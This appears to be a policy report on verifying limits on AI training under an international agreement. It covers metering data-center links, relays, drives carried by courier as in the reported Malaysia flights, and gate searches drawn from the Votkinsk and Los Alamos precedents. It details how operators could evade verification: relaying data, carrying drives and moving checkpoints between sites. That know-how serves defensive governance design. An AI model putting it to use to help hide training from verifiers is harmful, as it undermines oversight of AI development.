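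The proposed defenses include sheet-metal enclosures around groups of eight racks, filters on the power cables, and antennas to detect unexpected signals. Cooling water would fall through open air at one point, because a continuous column of water can carry signals. At every declared fiber, equipment controlled by the verifier would convert the light to an electrical signal and back, so light from the operator's own equipment would never leave the enclosure. This would prevent a hidden second wavelength from traveling along a declared fiber.

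MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The design comes from a three-week study, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and having experts attack it before anyone relies on it.

Taking racks apart at random would be a poor way for inspectors to find a single hidden transmitter. A site with 200,000 GPUs, at 72 per rack, has about 2,780 racks. If the operator had modified one of them, dismantling ten would have a 0.4% chance of including it, and at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack it could destroy $40 million of equipment. Checking the walls and ducts is more efficient because a hidden fiber has to cross the boundary, whichever rack it starts from.

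### When the declared endpoint passes the data on

A meter records traffic only as far as the next stop, which may be a building at the end of a private fiber or an internet address. The record does not show whether the computer there forwards the data elsewhere.

This far-end problem arises even when the operator has declared every link accurately. A data center might send files to a cloud region (a group of data centers through which a cloud company serves one area), and an undeclared site could download them from there. In the flow records, this could look identical to Cursor's legitimate transfers through Amazon's storage service. Rahman expects evaders to use virtual private networks, which route traffic through an intermediary, and servers that collect and redistribute training updates.

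A second meter at the far end of a private link lets the verifier compare the two totals. If one site sends 180 TB a day and its partner receives only 100 TB, some of the data has gone elsewhere. But an optical splitter along the route can copy the data without changing either total, so matching totals do not prove that only the partner received it.

Metering a relay's outgoing links as well as its incoming ones can reveal where the data goes next. Suppose a relay receives 180 TB a day from a declared facility and sends about the same amount to an unfamiliar address. The match in volume would give the verifier a reason to investigate that address, even if the relay had encrypted the data again. The relay's operator could weaken the match by storing files for weeks, sending one file to several places or mixing the files with other customers' traffic. The operator could also copy the files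 to hard drives, which no network meter would record.

In a large cloud region, 17 Gb/s may be a small part of the total traffic. The verifier would need the provider's records of which account uploaded each file and which accounts downloaded it. Requiring these records would extend the agreement to companies that may not own any covered chips, and to their customers' private data.

Inspectors who trace data to an undeclared site also need permission to inspect it. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and a country must grant access within 24 hours of an approved request. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year, unless the council changes the limit. Rahman's run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses 34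 sites, and a run based on Decoupled DiLoCo could continue after losing several sites. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections of suspected sites instead of inspecting them one at a time.

An agreement could reduce the need to trace data by allowing bulk transfers only to declared endpoints that have their own meters. This is practical for a site that only trains models, since it regularly exchanges data with few endpoints. An inference site has to send responses to users whose addresses can't be listed in advance, so it would need a separate link for them, with a daily limit per address.

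A limit of 1 GB a day per address would force an operator to use 180,000 cooperating addresses to send the 180 TB of daily updates in the trillion-parameter example. A 1 TB checkpoint would need only 1,000 addresses for one day, or 100 for ten days. Such limits are therefore much more effective against ongoing synchronization than against a single transfer of weights. They would also interfere with some legitimate business customers, who would have to register as declared endpoints.

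The two-key encryption that Harack and colleagues describe would also protect bulk transfers. The gateway would encrypt each file with one key from the operator and one from the verifier, and the verifier would supply its key only to gateways at approved sites. A relay or hidden splitter could still copy the file, but the operator could not read the copy without the verifier's key. This would not work for answers to ordinary users, who need to read them without the verifier's help. The receiving site would also need its own digital perimeter, because once its gateway has decrypted the file, the operator could send it out over any link the verifier has missed.

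## Hard drives flown to Malaysia

Even if a verifier meters every cable, people can carry data in and out of a data center on drives. According to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, a Chinese AI developer moved its training data and results this way. Four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives. The drives contained 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced NVIDIA chips at a Malaysian data center, and the engineers loaded the data there to train a model. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

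The engineers flew because they expected an internet transfer to take months, which suggests they had a slow connection. Sending 80 TB takes 74 days at 100 Mb/s, but 7.4 days at 1 Gb/s and 18 hours at 10 Gb/s. Before flying, the engineers spent more than eight weeks in China refining the data and the training program, because major changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country.

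Even at 100 Mb/s, 500 GB would take only 11 hours to send, so speed doesn't explain why the engineers carried the results home. They were flying back anyway, and the files would have fit on a single drive.

A meter on the data center's links would probably have detected the dataset if it had come over the network. The developer had about 2,400 GPUs, at eight per server. If they did only inference, they would receive about 1.4 TB of text prompts a day, scaled down from the 200,000-GPU estimate, so the 80 TB dataset equals about eight weeks of normal inbound traffic. Because the data arrived on hard drives, a meter would have recorded little inbound data while the chips were busy. A verifier could ask why, but a site that trains on stored or synthetic data produces the same record.

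The project was small by the standards of leading developers. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a Shanghai company that rented 2,300 newer NVIDIA chips in Indonesia. Tan considers that enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Even so, at the speed MIRI's figures imply, 2,400 H100s would take about five days to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement.

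Huang and Lin do not name the developer or the data center, and they rely on people involved in the project. Malaysia has not publicly confirmed the account.

### What the Malaysian government did

Malaysia's trade ministry responded on 18 June 2025 that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips*. It added that servers with NVIDIA chips were not controlled goods and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions within the law. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese companies to obey local laws but opposed pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China.

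In July, the ministry began requiring a permit to export AI chips of US origin or to move them through the country. The ministry's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (MITI, 2025), does not mention data or storage drives.

There is no public record of a finding on the hard drives. Malaysian police have been separately investigating the diversion of AI chips since April 2025, and the home minister said in November 2026 that the investigation was still under way, according to *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (The Straits Times, 2026). Malaysia still does not require data centers to disclose who uses their chips, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data center capacity serves the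 Chinese market.

The larger change came from the United States. As of May 2026, Tan described renting restricted chips abroad as perfectly legal for Chinese companies under US law. In November, the US Commerce Department issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule on overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. These data centers must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). According to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), they also need a license above 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get one.

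An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so 300 servers with eight H100s each would total 38 million, three times the threshold. The same number of older A100s would total just under 12 million. Because the rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, it applies whether the data arrives by cable or by plane. An agreement could add a similar customer register to its link records.

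### Why 80 terabytes is the right figure

Some outlets reported a much larger dataset. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* multiplies 80 TB per drive by 60 drives to get 4.8 PB. *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, the OECD's list of coverage of the story, includes a headline that refers to "massive petabyte data transfers".

The Journal's sentence gives 80 TB as the total for all the drives, or about 1.3 TB each, which is typical of a cheap portable hard drive. No hard drive on sale at the time could hold 80 TB. TechRadar's *Kioxia unveils 246TB SSD behemoth* mentions a 36 TB Seagate hard drive as the competition for the new solid-state drives (SSDs, which store data on chips instead of spinning disks). Sixty of those Seagate drives would hold 2.2 PB, less than half of the larger figure of 4.8 PB. Sixty drives could have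 held 4.8 PB only if they were SSDs, since some SSDs for data centers could already hold 122.88 TB each.

The whole dataset would have fit on three of the 36 TB drives, and Huang and Lin do not explain why the engineers took 60.

### Drives compared with network links

The speed of a delivery can be expressed as the bandwidth of a link that would move the same data in the same time:

equivalent bandwidth = 8 × size in bytes ÷ (copying time at the origin + travel time + copying time at the destination)

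For a trip that takes a day, and without counting the copying, the Malaysian dataset gives

8 × 80 TB ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.4 Gb/s

The mistaken 4.8 PB would give 444 Gb/s.

Copying can take longer than the flight. At an assumed 125 megabytes per second, writing 1.3 TB to a portable hard drive takes about three hours, and reading it takes another three. If the engineers connected all 60 drives at once, copying would add about six hours in total. If they connected one drive at a time, copying would take more than a week at each end.

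Drives have improved quickly since then. The memory maker Micron had begun shipping its 6600 ION by May 2026, according to Electronics360's *Micron now shipping data center 245 TB SSDs* (2026). HotHardware gives its capacity as 245.76 TB and calls it the largest commercially available SSD. StorageReview's *245TB KIOXIA LC9 SSD Sets New SSD Density Record* reports that a Kioxia drive of the same capacity writes at up to 3 GB/s and reads at up to 12 GB/s. At those speeds, filling the drive takes almost 23 hours and reading it takes under six.

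The table assumes one day of travel. The checkpoint is on an SSD with Kioxia's speeds.

| What the courier carries | Amount of data | Travel only | With copying at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 portable hard drives, copied all at once | 80 TB | 7.4 Gb/s | 5.9 Gb/s |
| 60 portable hard drives, copied one at a time | 80 TB | 7.4 Gb/s | 0.47 Gb/s |
| One 245.76 TB SSD | 246 TB | 23 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
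| 60 SSDs of 245.76 TB, copied all at once | 14.7 PB | 1,365 Gb/s | 625 Gb/s |
| One checkpoint | 1 TB | 93 Mb/s | 92 Mb/s |

Sixty of the largest SSDs would match the estimated outbound traffic of the 200,000-GPU inference site. Few operators could fill them that fast, because the storage at the origin would have to supply 180 GB/s.

An ordinary 1 Gb/s link moves a checkpoint faster than a courier carrying hard drives, but a bandwidth cap doesn't limit the courier. A 21 Mb/s cap would keep the 4-bit release of Kimi K3 from leaving over the network within a week, while a courier could still deliver it the next day. Stricter caps therefore make drives more attractive to a cheater.

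### Why a ban on drives would burden lawful users

Companies have moved data on physical media for years, often because they collect it in places without a fast connection. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, ships customers rugged storage boxes called Snowballs, which they fill and send back. AWS promotes them for collecting petabytes in the field. One model, which AWS discontinued in November 2024, held 80 TB, enough for the entire Malaysian dataset.

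AWS has since closed the service to new customers, although existing customers can still use the newer Snowball Edge devices. AWS recommends three alternatives for new customers. Its DataSync service sends data over the network at up to 10 Gb/s per task, and at that rate 80 TB would take about 18 hours. Customers can also book a visit to a Data Transfer Terminal, where they connect their own drives to Amazon's network, or hire a partner such as the drive maker Seagate to transport the data.

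The decline of Amazon's Snowball could make physical transfers harder to monitor. An agreement could have required Amazon to register each box and report where it went. But customers can bring any drive of their own to a terminal, so the verifier would need the provider to record what they upload.

A ban at AI data centers would also interfere with maintenance. Servers usually arrive with drives inside, and technicians replace the ones that fail. If each new server came with 30 TB of storage, three of them could bring in the Malaysian dataset before anyone connected them to a network.

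Strict link controls create a lawful need to deliver data on drives. At a training site with a 100 Mb/s cap, downloading DeepSeek's 130 TB of text would take four months, whereas one large SSD could bring it in a day or two. An air-gapped site would depend entirely on drive deliveries. An agreement would do better to permit declared deliveries and have operators copy the drives at a metered station inside the site. Guards would need to conduct searches and keep an inventory of storage media, because an operator could otherwise bypass the station.

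### Datasets and checkpoints travel well

Moving data on physical drives can remove two of the three signals from the link record completely. The first is the incoming dataset. An operator needs it only once, and a delay of a few days hardly matters in a run that lasts months. A 60 TB text dataset fills a quarter of one large SSD, and a petabyte of images fits on five.

Carrying models out is even easier. An 8 TB SSD, which TechRadar describes as the largest for ordinary consumers, could hold five copies of Kimi K3's 4-bit release or one copy of its 5.6 TB 16-bit weights. A full 34 TB training checkpoint of the model fits on Seagate's 36 TB hard drive.

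With a full checkpoint, an operator can also move an unfinished run from site to site. Suppose ten sites each train the same model for a month, one after another. Copying 34 TB onto an SSD, flying it to the next site and reading it back would take about 28 hours, so the nine moves would add only 10 or 11 days to a 300-day run. The sites would never exchange synchronization traffic, and each site's power and chip records would cover only a tenth of the run. This could keep each site's share of the training below a limit, though it doesn't make the run faster.

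### Synchronization depends on the delay

Drives have more than enough capacity for synchronization. In the Motif-sized example with an exchange at every step, the 105 PB that each site sends would fit on 428 of the largest SSDs. But the data would have to arrive in 167,000 separate deliveries, and both sites would have to wait for each one.

Low-communication training has the same problem to a lesser degree. In the trillion-parameter example, each site sends 17 Gb/s. A courier who left every day with a full 245.76 TB drive could carry 23 Gb/s on average. But the data would arrive about two days after copying began, whereas the sites exchange each part of the model every four minutes.

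To replace the link with hard drives, the operator would have to exchange updates far less often. One update at 4 bits per parameter is 0.5 TB and takes about three and a half minutes to copy onto an SSD and off again, so the interval between updates depends almost entirely on travel time. The table gives the number of training steps between deliveries for the 10-second steps of that example and the 47-second steps of the Motif-sized run.

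| Time between deliveries | 10-second steps | 47-second steps | Deliveries each way in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 360 | 77 | 2,160 |
| 8 hours | 2,880 | 610 | 270 |
| 1 day | 8,640 | 1,840 | 90 |
| 1 week | 60,500 | 12,900 | 13 |

Two sites in the same city could conceivably synchronize by car, with some loss of quality, because hourly deliveries would keep the interval below 500 steps, the longest in the test that Scher and Thiergart cite. Gate staff would probably notice 24 deliveries in each direction every day. Daily flights would require intervals of 1,840 to 8,640 steps, about 4 to 17 times the longest in that test.

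The sites could instead keep the intervals short and wait for the courier. With 10-second steps, 500 steps take 83 minutes, so if the chips sat idle during a one-day trip, they would run only about 5% of the time. The sites could also keep training while the update traveled, but it would be thousands of steps old when it arrived, far beyond the 10-step delay that barely affected quality in Google's streaming experiments.

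Reinforcement learning at scattered sites has a similar limit. If new weights had arrived only once a day, the volunteers in INTELLECT-2 would have worked with weights up to 67 steps old instead of two.

A bandwidth cap therefore still obstructs joint training across distant sites, even if operators can carry drives between them. That would change if researchers found a way to train large models well with only one exchange a day. The two sites could then train together for 90 days with 90 deliveries in each direction, and their external links would carry no synchronization traffic.

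## Checking what people carry through the gate at Votkinsk and Los Alamos

A person can carry a trained model out of a data center without any network meter detecting it, so a verifier would also have to check what goes through the gate. American inspectors did this outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, looking for objects several meters long. The US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos faced a problem closer to an AI data center's, because it had to account for tens of thousands of pocket-sized disks and drives.

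### A permanent post outside a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The treaty also banned production, which was difficult to check at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk because it had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25.

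The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside, according to the official history of the inspections reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Their first stages looked alike, and both missiles traveled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimeters.

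The two countries agreed that each could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the exits day and night but never enter the factory. The first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, allowed each site one main portal and at most two other exits, which had sensors. Shipments went through the portal as follows:

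1. The factory declared any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage.
2. Inspectors could weigh and measure any departing vehicle. Vehicles that were too small or too light left without further checks.
3. If a larger vehicle supposedly carried no missile, the factory had to prove that nothing inside could be one.
4. If it carried a permitted missile, inspectors could measure the canister and make an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also look inside an open canister.

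Inspectors could patrol the fence too, and aircraft could not land inside it except in an emergency.

At Magna, the size threshold was 3.68 meters in length and 1.02 meters in diameter, the dimensions of a Pershing II first stage. The two governments reduced the length to 3.25 meters in December 1989. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, and at first the Soviet inspectors checked the large ones with a measuring tape and a fixed rod.

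Hughes, a contractor, supplied 23 people for the American post, including engineers, linguists and chefs. A nurse who worked there described 12-hour shifts in a metal building full of monitoring equipment. The inspectors lived on about 2.5 acres. To leave, they had to request permission 24 hours in advance, and an escort always went with them.

### The dispute over the X-ray scanner

Looking inside eight canisters a year could deter cheating but would probably miss a single violation. If, for example, 80 missiles left in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random checks would have a 10% chance of finding it. The Americans therefore wanted to X-ray every missile with a scanner called CargoScan, and they did not consider the post fully operational without it.

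Twenty months after the inspectors arrived, the scanner was still not in use. In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to its magnetic tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the officials refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar stayed in a building at the American post until 9 March, when the factory removed it. The inspectors used their right to have the canister opened, but two more railcars left that day with only a manual inspection.

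US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on technical and operational changes. The scanner was working by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. In the Moscow Times, Lifflander (2015) calls the "Votkinsk missile crisis" a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

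A scanner at an AI data center could cause similar disputes, because images of servers might reveal trade secrets. The parties would have to agree in advance on what the scanner records, who keeps the images and what happens to a shipment during a dispute. They would also need a fallback for when the scanner is unavailable, as the Americans had with the canisters.

### Why the method suits missiles better than drives

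The posts provided strong evidence about whether banned missiles were leaving a particular factory. They could not detect production elsewhere, and the right to maintain the posts lasted only until 2001. The treaty ended in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) explains that the United States withdrew over Russian noncompliance, in a dispute about a cruise missile.

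Inspectors could let most vehicles through because of their size alone. A Pershing II first stage takes up about three cubic meters, almost 30,000 times the volume of a typical 2.5-inch SSD. A microSD card is the size of a fingernail, and the common SDXC standard allows it to hold up to 2 TB, enough for the 1.56 TB release of Kimi K3. To find something that small, inspectors would have to search every vehicle, bag and pocket.

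Inspectors at a data center would also have to search in both directions. The Votkinsk inspectors checked only what left the factory, but an operator might bring a training dataset into a data center. Unlike a missile, a model can also be copied. If an operator carried out a copy on a new drive and left the original in its rack, an inventory of the data center's drives would show nothing missing.

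### The missing disks at Los Alamos

In July 2004, Los Alamos had about 35,000 pieces of classified removable electronic media, such as disks and hard drives. Two disks from the laboratory's weapons physics directorate were missing in an inventory that month, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004). A week later, a laser accident partially blinded a student. On 16 July, the laboratory's director stopped all work except critical tasks.

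The disks had never existed. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) notes that reports of this were already circulating in mid-August. CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed* says the Energy Department later concluded that staff had recorded bar codes for two disks that were never made, and that a separate FBI investigation supported this finding. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), from GAO, the US Congress's auditors, adds that the employees responsible falsified the inventory to hide their mistake.

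Low-risk work resumed by mid-August 2004. Most activities in the highest risk category, which included work with classified media, resumed between October 2004 and February 2005. The shutdown officially ended in May 2005. The laboratory estimated its cost at $121 million, while the federal agency that oversees the laboratory gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO considers neither figure accurate, because the laboratory did not track how much time employees spent on the shutdown.

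Either figure would also overstate the cost of the missing disks, since the shutdown covered safety problems as well. The Energy Department's other sites are a better guide to the cost of a media search. They had to stop using the most sensitive classified media until they accounted for all of it, and together reported costs of $13.2 million. Almost all resumed work within six weeks.

The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, received only $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million fee, according to Fox News' *Missing Disks That Caused Los Alamos Scare Never Existed*.

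Los Alamos responded mainly by reducing the number of objects it had to track. After reports of missing media in late 2003, it had already cut its holdings from more than 80,000 pieces to about 35,000 by moving information to secure networks and destroying the disks. During the shutdown, it destroyed another 15,000 and put the remaining 20,000 in 20 central libraries. Security specialists ran the libraries and counted the contents every day at first, then every week.

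An AI data center could keep its spare and portable drives in similar libraries, but not the drives running in its servers. It could also replace some deliveries with network transfers, as Los Alamos did, but this would require a faster metered link. The Energy Department's inspector general, Friedman, still found problems at Los Alamos after the shutdown, despite the better storage.

### When a bad record looks like a theft

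The phantom disks were one of several failures to keep track of disks at the weapons laboratories. In December 2003, Los Alamos could not find ten classified disks, and officials thought that staff might have destroyed them as planned without logging it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. GAO mentions another disk that the laboratory had destroyed without proper paperwork. Sandia National Laboratories, a second weapons laboratory, discovered that a floppy disk was missing during a full inventory in June 2004, according to its *Sandia Labs searches for missing floppy disk*.

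In each case, the inventory alone was not enough to distinguish a clerical error from a theft. The reverse error, failing to register a drive when it arrives, is more dangerous for a verifier because the drive can leave again without creating a discrepancy.

A dishonest operator could also make clerical errors on purpose, so that inspectors come to treat missing drives as routine. An agreement would need a response between ignoring a discrepancy and shutting down the site. Inspectors could first recount the drives in the affected area, review camera footage and check the destruction log, with a deadline of a few days. Repeated discrepancies in the same area, or among drives that had held model weights, would justify a wider search.

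### What an AI data center would need

The controls in the table are based on lessons from the two precedents and on the ways an operator could move data on drives. None would be enough on its own.

| Control | What it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A serial number for every drive | Removing a registered drive | The operator can copy its data to another drive |
| Sealed ports and drive bays | Copying data to an unregistered drive | Technicians have to break seals to make repairs |
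| Destruction of failed drives on site | Sending data out on a supposedly broken drive | Someone can swap the drive first |
| Searches at entrances and exits | Carrying unregistered drives | Memory cards are easy to miss |
| Regular reconciliation of the inventory | Hiding the loss of a drive | Clerical errors look like thefts |

Disabling ports in software would not be enough, because the operator controls the software and could copy a model like Kimi K3 through a fast USB port in under half an hour. Sealing two ports on each of 25,000 servers would take 50,000 seals, more than twice as many as the IAEA uses worldwide. Inspectors could instead seal the cabinet doors. At four servers per cabinet, the front doors would need about 6,250 seals.

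Repairs would break some of those seals every day. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, based on Meta's experience training Llama 3. An inspector would have to watch or film each cabinet that a technician opened, check any parts going in or out, and apply a new seal.

Inspectors would have to witness the destruction of each failed drive, even if its data were encrypted, because the operator has the key. They would compare the drive's label with the register and, if the drive still responded, with the serial number stored in its electronics. SSDs need finer shredding than hard drives because any memory chip that survives intact may still contain data.

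### How many drives inspectors would have to track

If the 200,000-GPU site used NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers, which have eight GPUs and ten drives each, its 25,000 servers would have 250,000 drives. If its shared storage had the same capacity per GPU as the 504-GPU cluster described earlier, it would hold about 890 PB, which would fill another 30,000 drives of 30 TB each.

The verification system would also need its own drives. The Secure Gateway Device may require storing a year of outbound traffic, which at 600 Gb/s would fill another 79,000 drives.

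Backblaze has reported annual failure rates of roughly 1% to 2% for its hard drives in recent years. The SSDs in AI servers may fail more or less often, so the table shows both ends of that range.

| Use | Drives | Failures a year at 1% | Failures a year at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside GPU servers | 250,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Shared storage | 30,000 | 300 | 600 |
| A year of recorded traffic | 79,000 | 790 | 1,580 |
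| Total | 359,000 | 3,590 | 7,180 |

Inspectors would have to witness the destruction of 10 to 20 failed drives a day and register as many replacements. Routine upgrades would be a bigger task. If the operator replaced all its equipment every five years, about 72,000 old drives would be retired each year and as many new ones would arrive. Including failures at a 1% rate, the register would need about 150,000 entries a year, or 410 a day. Most of these drives would come and go in large batches, so a small team could record them.

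Checking that every registered drive is still present would take longer. At ten seconds per drive, a full count would take about 1,000 person-hours, or four eight-hour shifts for a team the size of the Votkinsk post. Drives inside a server's casing would be slower to reach. The servers could report the drives' serial numbers automatically, but the operator could falsify those reports.

Random sampling works for network records but is a poor way to find one missing drive, because a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including it.

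The full count would also turn up clerical errors. At the rate of two nonexistent disks among 35,000 pieces, the AI site's register would list about 20 drives that did not exist. If someone had also stolen a real drive, inspectors would have to identify the one theft among 21 discrepancies.

### What searches can catch

Suppose that each search has a probability q of finding a hidden memory card, and that the operator sends n couriers with one card each. If the searches are independent, the chance that every courier gets through is

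(1 − q)ⁿ

A search that finds one memory card in five would let a single courier with a complete model through 80% of the time. The same search would work much better against a 60 TB dataset split among 30 couriers, each carrying a 2 TB card, because all 30 would get through only about 0.1% of the time. An operator could instead put the dataset on one large SSD, but an SSD is easier to find than a memory card.

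Searches would be most effective against synchronization. Over the 2,160 hourly deliveries of a 90-day run, even searches that found only one card in a hundred would almost certainly catch some. However, the formula underestimates the operator's chance of avoiding detection, because someone who finds a reliable hiding place can use it again.

The guards would also have to answer to the verifier. Los Alamos wanted to keep its disks, so it could use its own security staff. Under an agreement, the operator may itself be trying to move the data and could tell its guards not to check.

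### Where AI proposals leave physical security open

Scher and Thiergart's proposal is the closest to Votkinsk. They suggest that everything entering or leaving a data center pass through jointly monitored portals, an idea they base on START, a later US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Their main concern is the theft of AI chips, and they expect existing fences and cameras to be enough if both sides can monitor them. They do not discuss storage media, which fences and cameras would be much less effective at detecting.

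Baker and colleagues mention checking the verifier's staff for storage devices as they leave a separate computer cluster, which the verifier runs to analyze the operator's data. The checks are meant to stop staff from taking secrets home, though Baker and colleagues acknowledge that bribery could defeat such measures. At an AI data center under an agreement, the same checks would apply to the operator's staff instead.

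Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the site but do not work out how, and they call for physical security specialists to attack the design. They compare the situation to an insider threat, since the aim is to stop the operator from communicating secretly with its own machines.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspections are ready to use now but take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors did monitor Votkinsk continuously, though this was expensive. Stationing 30 people at each of 100 data centers would take 3,000 staff. The organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's analysis of inspection rules in 33 arms control treaties.

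Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous remote monitoring for AI, with on-site inspections mainly as a backup when the data look unusual. This would not work well for drives, because someone could carry one out without changing the site's power use or network traffic, so gate checks would have to continue even when the remote data looked normal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that inspectorates cannot match AI engineers' salaries, but this matters less for gate checks, which depend more on searching and record-keeping skills.

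Workers at a site could provide evidence that searches miss. Scher and colleagues note that data centers depend on many kinds of workers, including operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. They suggest limited international interviews as spot checks. Inspectors could ask technicians about unexplained drive replacements, broken seals or requests to carry equipment out, and compare the answers with the register.
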